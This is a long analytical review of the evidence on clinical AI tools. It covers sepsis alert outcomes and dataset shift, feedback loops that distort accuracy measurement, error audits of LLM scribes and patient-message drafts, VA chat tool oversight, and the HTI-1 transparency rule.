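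Such an adjustment can be right, since the alert went live in December and sepsis mortality may well be higher in winter. But the two earlier winters in the data included large waves of COVID-19, so the model may have predicted too many deaths for the third. Every hospital in the study had the alert during those 145 days, so there was no direct check on the 11.4%.

The evidence on care is somewhat better. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis tests and treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, with increases at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly at only one. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor, but nurses probably promised this more often for patients who looked obviously ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

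COMPOSER probably improved care a little and may have saved lives. Its mortality estimate comes from ten times as many patients as MetroHealth's antibiotic result but is less reliable, because MetroHealth assigned patients randomly. Increasing the sample size doesn't remove bias from changes over time, but random assignment protects against it.

### Epic's case from its customers

When the second Michigan study appeared in 2024, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model had published benefits for patients. The spokesperson cited 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, without greater antibiotic use. The antibiotic claim closely matches the results of the MetroHealth trial and has good support, at least for one emergency department.

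The first claim is much harder to accept as an effect of the alert. At a hospital where 20% of sepsis patients die, 44% lower odds of death would mean a death rate of about 12%. Conlon and colleagues found that death rates differed by only two percentage points between patients who got timely antibiotics and those who got them late. An alert would have to do far more than speed up treatment by 40 minutes to lower the death rate by eight points.

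Other customer results compare one year with another. Epic (2019) reported that Lee Health in Florida had reduced sepsis mortality by 20% since 2015. Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018, so most of that period came before Lee Health could use the model, unless it had early access. Lee Health also introduced a treatment protocol and a detailed checklist along with the alert.

Ochsner (2024), a health system based in Louisiana, reported that its risk-adjusted mortality index for sepsis fell by nearly 20% between 2022 and 2023, with 112 additional lives saved. The index compares deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were. Results improved at 23 of 28 sites, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Ochsner combined Epic's model with support from remote nurses, and 2022 began during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. The figure of 112 comes from comparing the two years,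 and nobody knows how many of those lives the model saved.

Better diagnosis alone can lower the mortality rate by a similar amount. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients, of whom 20 die. The next year, an alert prompts staff to diagnose 25 additional mild cases, of whom one dies. Mortality drops from 20% to 16.8%, a relative fall of 16%, even though the alert saved no lives. Risk adjustment can correct for this only if staff record illness severity the same way in both years.

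These designs are common in the field. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, included 22 studies with 19,580 patients, and only one was a randomised trial. Epic's evidence is therefore not unusually weak, and Epic is right that customers have published favourable results. But the evidence that alerts led to faster antibiotics in one well-organised emergency department is much stronger than the evidence that they greatly reduced deaths across Epic's customers.

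### When the response matters more than the score

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use and concluded that benefit seems to depend as much on how alerts reach staff and what staff do next as on how well the model ranks patients. Nine studies of different tools can't establish the relative size of those effects, but several individual results are consistent with their conclusion.

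Advance Alert Monitor is a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed its hourly scores, so ward staff did not have to check every alert. Across 19 hospitals, patients were 16% less likely, in relative terms, to die within 30 days of an alert than patients at hospitals that had not yet introduced the system. The hospitals adopted it at different times but not in random order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

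*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of alerts from Epic's Deterioration Index, which led a nurse and a physician to meet about the patient. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. The alert and meeting reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. This is good evidence for patients near the threshold, but not for those with very high scores.

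In a trial included in the same review, Scott and colleagues switched on septic shock alerts from two machine-learning models at different sites in random order. The main measure of early treatment was practically the same with and without visible alerts (39.0% and 38.9%), and neither shock nor time to antibiotics changed materially. The cause could be weak predictions, alerts that added nothing to what clinicians already knew, or a response that was already as fast as the department could manage.

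Even a perfect prediction would not help in the last two cases. If antibiotics take an hour to arrive because the pharmacy is short of staff, alerting the doctor does not shorten the wait. At MetroHealth, the alert also went to the pharmacist, which may be why the time from order to dose fell.

### The COVID-19 alert surge

Even with a good workflow, a hospital can lose the benefit of sepsis alerts when its patients change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused its ESM alerts because nurses were reporting too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts at four health systems, including Michigan, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

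| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Cancelled operations explain part of the rising share, because they removed fairly healthy patients who seldom triggered alerts, but they can't explain the rising total, because removing patients doesn't add alerts. At least 410 of the daily alerts in the fifth row must therefore reflect new patients or sicker ones.

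*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls this an extreme case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. Before the pandemic, a fever in hospital was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Once wards filled with COVID-19 patients, many fevers had another cause. Karandeep Singh co-wrote the letter and had direct knowledge of the decision as chair of Michigan's committee.

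The 24-hospital study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, although the letter calls them spurious. Many of the flagged patients were probably in danger. An alert could correctly identify such a patient and still be unhelpful, because hospitals had built their sepsis workflows around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat viruses.

Nurses noticed the high number of alerts before anyone had measured it. Singh told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". Michigan's pause in alerts was temporary. Wong and colleagues report that it was using version 1 for live alerts before it switched to version 2 in 2024.

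Simply tracking the share of patients with an alert could also have given a warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, that share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average, or about 10.3%, would have gone off in the second week after the first case, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. A single hospital's share would vary more, so its alarm might come later.

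Hospitals already knew in April 2020 that their patients had changed. Counting alerts would be more useful for detecting less obvious changes, such as a new laboratory test, a merger with a rural hospital or an update to the record software. Finlayson and colleagues list all three as possible causes of dataset shift. They recommend that committees watch for such changes and that clinicians have an easy way to report odd alerts. Counting alerts is quick because nobody has to decide first which patients had sepsis, but it can't detect when a model raises the usual number of alerts for the wrong patients.

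### How a useful alert can look inaccurate

To catch that kind of failure, a hospital has to compare alerts with outcomes, but the alerts may have changed those outcomes. Sardar Ansari and colleagues described this problem in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Clinicians can often prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone.

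In an invented example of such a model, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure without alerts. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. After go-live, staff treat all 200 and prevent low blood pressure in 30 of them.

| | Silent trial | After go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low blood pressure | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged patients with low blood pressure | 60 | 30 |
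| Unflagged patients with low blood pressure | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. A committee that looked only at sensitivity and PPV might switch it off while it was preventing 30 cases per 1,000 patients.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model of patient deterioration and simulated clinicians treating more of the patients it flagged, with increasingly effective treatments. The measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions never changed. It can fall below 0.5 because successful treatment prevents deterioration in patients with high scores, so those who still deteriorate have lower scores than most other patients.

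Sepsis alerts can also raise the measured PPV and sensitivity, by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case. Suppose the alerts in the example also turned 20 other flagged patients into recorded cases. The PPV would be 25% and the sensitivity 56%, both close to the silent-trial results, so stable accuracy after go-live is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### Measuring accuracy while the alert is live

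The most direct way to avoid distorted accuracy figures is to keep hiding the alert for a random group of patients, though this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on it. MetroHealth could have used its control group to measure accuracy without this distortion, as well as to compare outcomes.

A hospital can instead track the outcomes it wants to improve, such as deaths or time to antibiotics. This shows whether care is getting better or worse, but not why. Deaths may rise because the model has deteriorated, because staff have stopped responding to alerts, or because more patients are seriously ill in winter.

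Researchers have also proposed including treatment as an input to the model, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the patients they are most worried about, so a model may learn to associate treatment with high risk and raise its prediction just as the treatment lowers the risk. Feng and colleagues instead use running totals of prediction errors to test whether performance has changed. Their method doesn't estimate the size of the change, and in simulations one version became less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grew.

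Ansari and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

corrected PPV = observed PPV + (prevented cases ÷ alerts)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − [unflagged cases ÷ (observed cases + prevented cases)]

In the example, the corrected PPV is 15% + 30/200 = 30% and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 40/100 = 60%, the same values as in the silent trial.

The hospital has to estimate the 30 prevented cases from the number of additional patients treated and the effect of the treatment, because it can't count them directly. In the example, the alerts led to 200 additional treatments, each with a 15% chance of preventing a case. If the hospital assumed a 10% chance, it would add back only 20 cases and get a PPV of 25% and a sensitivity of 56%. Estimating the treatment effect from ordinary records is hard, because treated patients usually differ from untreated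 ones in ways the records don't fully capture.

The negative predictive value needs no correction if the alerts affect only the care of flagged patients. A hospital could therefore track how often unflagged patients turn out to have sepsis. A rise from 5% to 7% would suggest that the model was missing more cases, or that patients in general had become sicker. The assumption fails if staff check unflagged patients less carefully because there was no alert.

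The correction formulas also apply only to tools that make one prediction per patient or stay. The ESM makes 96 predictions a day for each patient, so a hospital would first have to reduce each stay to a single yes or no. Whether an alert occurred at any point in a long stay is a crude summary of what staff saw.

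## Studies of LLM tools in hospital use

People usually have to read an LLM tool's output to judge it, which is slow. So the largest studies measure how often clinicians use these tools and how much time the tools save. Studies that count errors usually cover a few hundred outputs.

### Drafts of replies to patients

Clinicians do not use most of the replies to patients that LLMs draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%. Arnett reports that 61 clinicians in an 11-month pilot at Stanford Medicine Children's Health used drafts for about 13% of messages in paediatrics and 18% in obstetrics.

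The paediatric clinicians at Stanford thought the drafts saved them about 1.2 minutes per message. NYU researchers measured a smaller saving of about 20 seconds, or 7% of the response time, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Time spent looking at unused drafts can easily cancel a saving of this size. If a doctor answers 100 messages and saves 20 seconds on each of the 20 drafts she uses, she saves 400 seconds, but glancing at each of the other 80 drafts for five seconds also takes 400 seconds. The NYU system also generated drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

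Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that clinicians at UC San Diego spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies, but the time they took to reply did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. Raters often found the drafts as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies, and sometimes more empathetic, but in live pilots nearly all drafts needed editing before sending.

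Many of those pilots used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In 2026, a Dartmouth-led team presented a newer test of six commercial models, based on more than 146,000 primary care conversations (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*). The drafts frequently contained errors and irrelevant details, and often failed to ask the follow-up questions a doctor would ask (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, said that heavy editing can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The strongest models on sale at the end of 2026 came out after this test and may well do better.

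A stronger model would not fix every fault, though. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined AI replies to 139 general and 62 clerical messages at Ohio State. Half of the general replies were good at building rapport, but 37% were weak at gathering information and 40% at giving patients the information they needed. The model had access to patients' medications but not their clinic notes, and a stronger model in the same product would also have lacked the notes.

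The most dangerous fault in a reply is failing to tell a patient with urgent symptoms to seek care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an LLM pipeline to count errors in drafts and found 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 overall. Clinicians were evidently good at rejecting bad drafts, but missed escalations, missing advice on when to seek help and other subtle errors of reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used than in all drafts. These subtle errors may still have been less frequent in the drafts they used. For example, if rejecting bad drafts removed 70% of the obvious errors and 40% of the missed escalations, both would be rarer, but missed escalations would be a larger share of the remaining errors.

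### Summaries of the chart

The best-known concern about AI summaries is that they contain invented facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, often because it was clearer or more complete.

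The raters labelled only one of the 11 inaccuracies a hallucination, meaning content the model made up. According to the summary, a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medication because of "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. A hurried reader would have no reason to doubt the summary, because doctors usually raise a dose when control worsens.

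Summaries for patients have a clearer benefit. In the trial of simplified CT reports mentioned earlier, patients' median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and they said they understood more. A hospital could reasonably accept some errors in exchange for this benefit if a radiologist checks each simplified report before the patient sees it.

Errors can also spread from one LLM tool to another. If an AI scribe adds "possible pneumonia" to a note although the doctor never suggested it, a summariser that later reads the chart may repeat the diagnosis, and the next doctor sees it in two places. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding AI-written notes to older hospital records. Cautiously worded but unsupported diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. A clinician co-author checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed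 with the automated evaluator on 22.

The added notes were synthetic, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in a real hospital. But it gives hospitals a reason to test a summariser on recent charts, because charts from before a hospital introduced scribes would not contain the scribes' errors.

### Time and workload with visit scribes

Visit scribes have better evidence than the other LLM tools, including randomised trials. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual care between November 2024 and January 2025. The trial included 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis that also gives the results for task load:

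| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 24,696 | 23,653 |
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent on notes, compared with usual care | −1.7% (could be chance) | −9.5% |
| Change in task load on a four-item scale | −39.9 points | −31.7 points |

The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which diluted any effect. If all of Nabla's time saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, it cut note time in those visits by roughly a third. DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, although they saved little or no time. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note, or physicians may have reported what they hoped to feel, since they knew which group they were in.

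A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US academic centres with colleagues who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Their total time in the record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record. Garewal adds that adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, but the study compared changes over time, which removes fixed differences in how fast clinicians write.

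The largest claims concern burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and 30 days is short enough that the tool's novelty may have affected the result. The meta-analysis found 13 studies of scribes, two of them randomised. The range of effects on burnout that it calculated for the next hospital included the possibility of no benefit.

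### What error audits of scribes found

None of these findings shows whether the notes are accurate. In the randomised trial of DAX and Nabla, physicians answered survey questions about errors, but the notes were not audited.

UC Davis Health did check notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report what the physicians found in 356 of their own drafts:

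| Fault | Drafts with the fault | Drafts in which it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one fault that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft said a patient had diabetes when she did not, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. About two-thirds of the drafts had no fault that posed any risk.

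Public auditors in Canada found worse results in a smaller test. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings before approving 20 scribes for purchase. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which reviewed the evaluators' comments, nine of the 20 approved scribes fabricated information, such as a statement that the doctor found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

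These vendors passed because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. A vendor needed 371 points to pass and could get them with a zero for accuracy. Vendors also generated the notes on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Each product was tested on two recordings, which can show that a scribe makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often.

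Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer scribes are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026)). Newer scribes probably are better on average, but they still make the same kinds of mistakes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. The consultations were recorded or scripted, without real patients. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. It and a second AI model then tried to refute each reported error, and a third model settled disagreements.

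Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) still contained at least one error. In one note, a scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products produced notes on telephone consultations that described physical examinations that had not taken place.

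The scribes had no access to a patient record, which made the test harsher. Excluding invented identities and dates, since a record could have supplied the correct ones, lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but they aren't fairly comparable because the first product received a written transcript while the other two worked from audio.

### Omissions and inventions

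At UC Davis, omissions were more common than inventions, but a smaller share of them were serious (11%, compared with 22% of inventions). Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2025 study of LLM-written notes, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences. The model invented content in 1.5% of sentences and omitted 3.5% of the relevant ones, rates cited in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The doctors rated 44% of the inventions as major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

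Busch argues that omissions are more worrying because readers can't see them, which is still reasonable. An invented diabetes diagnosis will surprise a doctor who knows the patient, whereas a missing symptom may not. The figures from UC Davis and Asgari show how harmful each kind of fault would be if it stayed in the note, but how many faults stay there depends on how many the doctor notices.

Errors also look much rarer when they are counted per sentence rather than per note. If each note has 30 sentences and 1.5% of sentences contain a fabrication, spread randomly across notes, about 36% of notes will contain at least one. A vendor can still advertise the product as "98.5% accurate" by counting sentences.

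### How the reviewer changes the error rate

UC Davis found faults that posed some risk in about 32% of drafts, and Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3%. The two figures are similar mostly by coincidence, because the error rate depends on the standard used. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes they re-examined contained an error, depending on the standard.

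Clinicians can't easily settle which standard is right. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 errors from the published count, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

Bergman and colleagues, who work for a vendor, tested one product on 385 consultations and reported two rates for the same notes, which Fox and colleagues quote as 24.4% of notes with an automated reviewer and 6.2% with clinicians working unaided. If a hospital sees 6% from one vendor and 24% from another, the difference may come only from how the notes were reviewed. The same problem arises when comparing sepsis models that used different definitions of sepsis, but it may be worse here because sepsis at least has published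 definitions.

Doctors' own notes are a useful comparison, but they have faults too. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many were omissions, and a doctor may have good reason to leave a fact out of a short note. Still, a hospital that requires error-free notes from a scribe is setting a higher standard than its doctors meet.

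Reddy and colleagues compared notes by AI scribes and clinicians for the Veterans Health Administration, using recordings of five acted primary care visits. UW Medicine reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing the source of each. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*.

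These conditions favoured the humans somewhat, because they could write from a recording without a patient in the room. Some recordings were also difficult. Two had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask (The Hospitalist). The rating scale is also a weak point. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale had a correlation of only 0.07. But a gap of more than 23 points is hard to attribute to inconsistent scoring, particularly since the raters didn't know which notes were whose.

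### Differences between sites and versions

The nearest equivalent of the nine-hospital sepsis study would test one LLM tool at several hospitals, with the same reviewers applying one standard, and report an error rate for each hospital. Bergman and colleagues' study comes close because it tested one product in five countries, but the error rates that Fox and colleagues quote from it combine all five countries. Rotenstein and colleagues covered five centres but measured time rather than errors.

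Other evidence also suggests that error rates vary with the setting. In Fox and colleagues' test, 43.4% of notes from UK primary care consultations contained an error, compared with 28.3% of notes from US outpatient visits and fewer than a fifth of notes from scripted scenarios. The products and review method were the same, but the recordings differed in quality, length and style as well as country, so the cause of the difference is unclear. For a hospital, the size of the gap matters more than the cause, because the hospital's clinics may differ just as much from a vendor's test recordings.

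Specialties within one health system also differ in how much they edit drafts. At UC Davis, family physicians typically changed 8% of the words in a draft, compared with 34% for ear, nose and throat specialists. The 34% figure comes from only 21 notes and may partly reflect the habits of a few doctors. Even so, approving a scribe for surgeons based on a pilot in family medicine would be risky.

Evidence on updates is harder to get, because hospitals often can't tell when a vendor has updated a tool. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested provided a version number, so the researchers could record only the dates on which they generated the notes. Most of the notes were from August 2026 and the rest from June, and the vendors could have changed their products in between.

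The New York study of message drafts did cover a change, to the prompt rather than the model, and use of the drafts rose by two-thirds. That is a large effect for a few lines of text, although other things may have changed over those months. The study measured how much clinicians liked the drafts, which may not reflect their accuracy. Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, told Arnett that new versions do not always perform better than old ones and that hospitals should review outputs, especially after updates.

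### How many errors clinicians catch

Vendors and hospitals rely on the clinician to correct the draft before it enters the record or reaches the patient. The UC Davis audit can't measure how well this works. The physicians who reviewed the drafts were also the people who would have corrected them, so any faults they overlooked are missing from the table.

At a rate of 5.3%, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a serious fault that a physician could recognise. Nobody knows how many of these faults remained in the final notes. In the vendor's data on edits to 960 notes, physicians left 15% unchanged. That figure isn't alarming in itself, because about two-thirds of the drafts had no fault that posed a risk. Physicians apparently edited many sound drafts for style, so a high editing rate is poor evidence that they were finding errors. Individual physicians changed between 2% and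 69% of words on average, so they probably weren't all checking equally carefully.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly notes that few edits can mean either that the model is accurate or that the reader is inattentive. It also describes a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from records. When the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time, so an edit can introduce an error as well as remove one.

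In surveys, clinicians say they don't check all AI-drafted text. Respondents in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of it on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have skipped only the passages that rarely contain errors, which would be a sensible use of their time. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less.

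Experiments can measure missed errors more directly because the researchers know where the errors are. Fox and colleagues report that in a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing text with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Automated graders did much worse with omissions than with added or altered content, so human readers seem to have an advantage there. But physicians could miss half of both kinds of error and still catch them equally often, so the similar rates are reassuring only if both are high.

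The way clinicians edit an LLM's draft can also affect its accuracy. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an LLM draft themselves, or by telling the LLM what to change. Telling the LLM what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the researchers saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A product that encourages clinicians to instruct the LLM instead of editing directly could therefore save time but weaken the clinician review that the hospital relies on.

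### Rare serious errors

A sample of a few hundred notes will probably miss rare errors. If an error that could kill a patient occurs once in 10,000 notes, a review of 356 notes has about a 3.5% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 notes. UC Davis has more than 1.9 million patient encounters a year, so if a scribe wrote a note for each, about 190 notes a year would contain this error.

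These audits also don't show what happens to patients. A wrong dose in a note harms a patient only if the doctor overlooks it and somebody later acts on it, and a pharmacist or the patient may catch it first. Scribes could also improve care, since clinicians in the burnout study said they paid more attention to their patients. Measuring the balance of harm and benefit would take a much larger trial than the existing ones, because most visits lead to no serious event regardless of who writes the note.

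Hospitals usually learn about rare harm from incident reports. These reports can reveal harm from an AI tool only if staff can tell that the tool was involved, which can be hard, as it has been at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The VA provides two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that its staff may use with patient information. A clinician pastes in clinical information with an instruction and can copy the answer into the record. In January 2026, the VA's inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI (VA Office of Inspector General, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

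The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report in June. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. According to the report, nobody at the VA centrally reviewed such prompts or tested their output.

The VA was also piloting a visit scribe, which does tasks similar to those in many of those prompts. It classed the scribe as "high-impact" AI, a federal category that requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It didn't put the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to a search engine, in that category. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

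VA leaders based their approach on federal policy, which directed agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". That is sensible for a tool that rewrites emails, but the same policy also required safeguards in proportion to the risk. For clinical notes, the approach left risk management to individual clinicians using untested prompts.

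The inspectors found no mention of AI in the VA's patient safety reports, of which staff file about 180,000 a year. Their search could have missed harm caused by the tools, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in the record marked which notes a chat tool had drafted. A nurse who reported a wrong dose would probably not have known that an LLM had written it. The inspectors described a risk but no injured patient, so their findings do not establish that harm occurred.

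The VA accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It plans to require performance assessments before clinical use of the chat tools and monitoring afterwards, with a target date of April 2027. It also plans to add an AI category to its safety reports.

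## What vendors must disclose and what they do disclose

Auditing a scribe's notes takes doctors many hours, so a committee usually begins with what the vendor discloses. Epic drew criticism in 2021 for keeping its performance documents confidential. LLM vendors generally disclose even less about their finished products, but developers publish much more about the base models inside those products than Epic published about the ESM. Since January 2025, a federal rule has also entitled hospitals to a fixed list of facts about some tools, but the government has decided to drop it.

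### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, decides what health record software must be able to do to be certified. Companies don't have to certify their software, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

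In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which gave developers until the end of that year to supply 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool in their certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes the list: the tool's developer and funder, its intended purpose and patients, its training data, its known risks, its validation results, and plans for its maintenance and monitoring. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds uses outside the tool's scope and any use of data on demographics or social conditions. Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and let users reach them from the software, directly or through a link.

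For a sepsis alert, such a page would provide some of the information that outsiders lacked about the ESM in 2021. But HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy and didn't require developers to test their tools on outside patients. If there was no external validation, the software only had to indicate that the information was unavailable. The list also had no separate entry for how the vendor's test dated the onset of sepsis or which of a patient's scores it counted, both of which mattered a great deal at Michigan.

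Only users of the software could read the attributes. The public could see a summary of each developer's risk-management practices, but it didn't have to include accuracy figures for each tool. The four-system study of ESM v2 suggests that little information reached outsiders. Its researchers worked at hospitals that used the model, yet their source for Epic's accuracy range was a meeting with Epic employees over a month after the attributes became due. Perhaps the attributes didn't include the figures, or the researchers saw no point in citing a page that their readers couldn't open.

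### Whether LLM features counted

HTI-1 applied to "predictive decision support interventions", which it defined as software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. An LLM learns from training data, so whether the rule covered an LLM tool depended mainly on whether the tool's output supported a decision. A chart assistant that lists likely causes of a patient's dizziness clearly does this. A scribe that only writes up the visit arguably does not, although the next doctor may rely on the note.

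ONC evidently thought the rule covered at least some LLM features. When it proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to drop the requirements, it described them as transparency about "a predictive or generative AI application".

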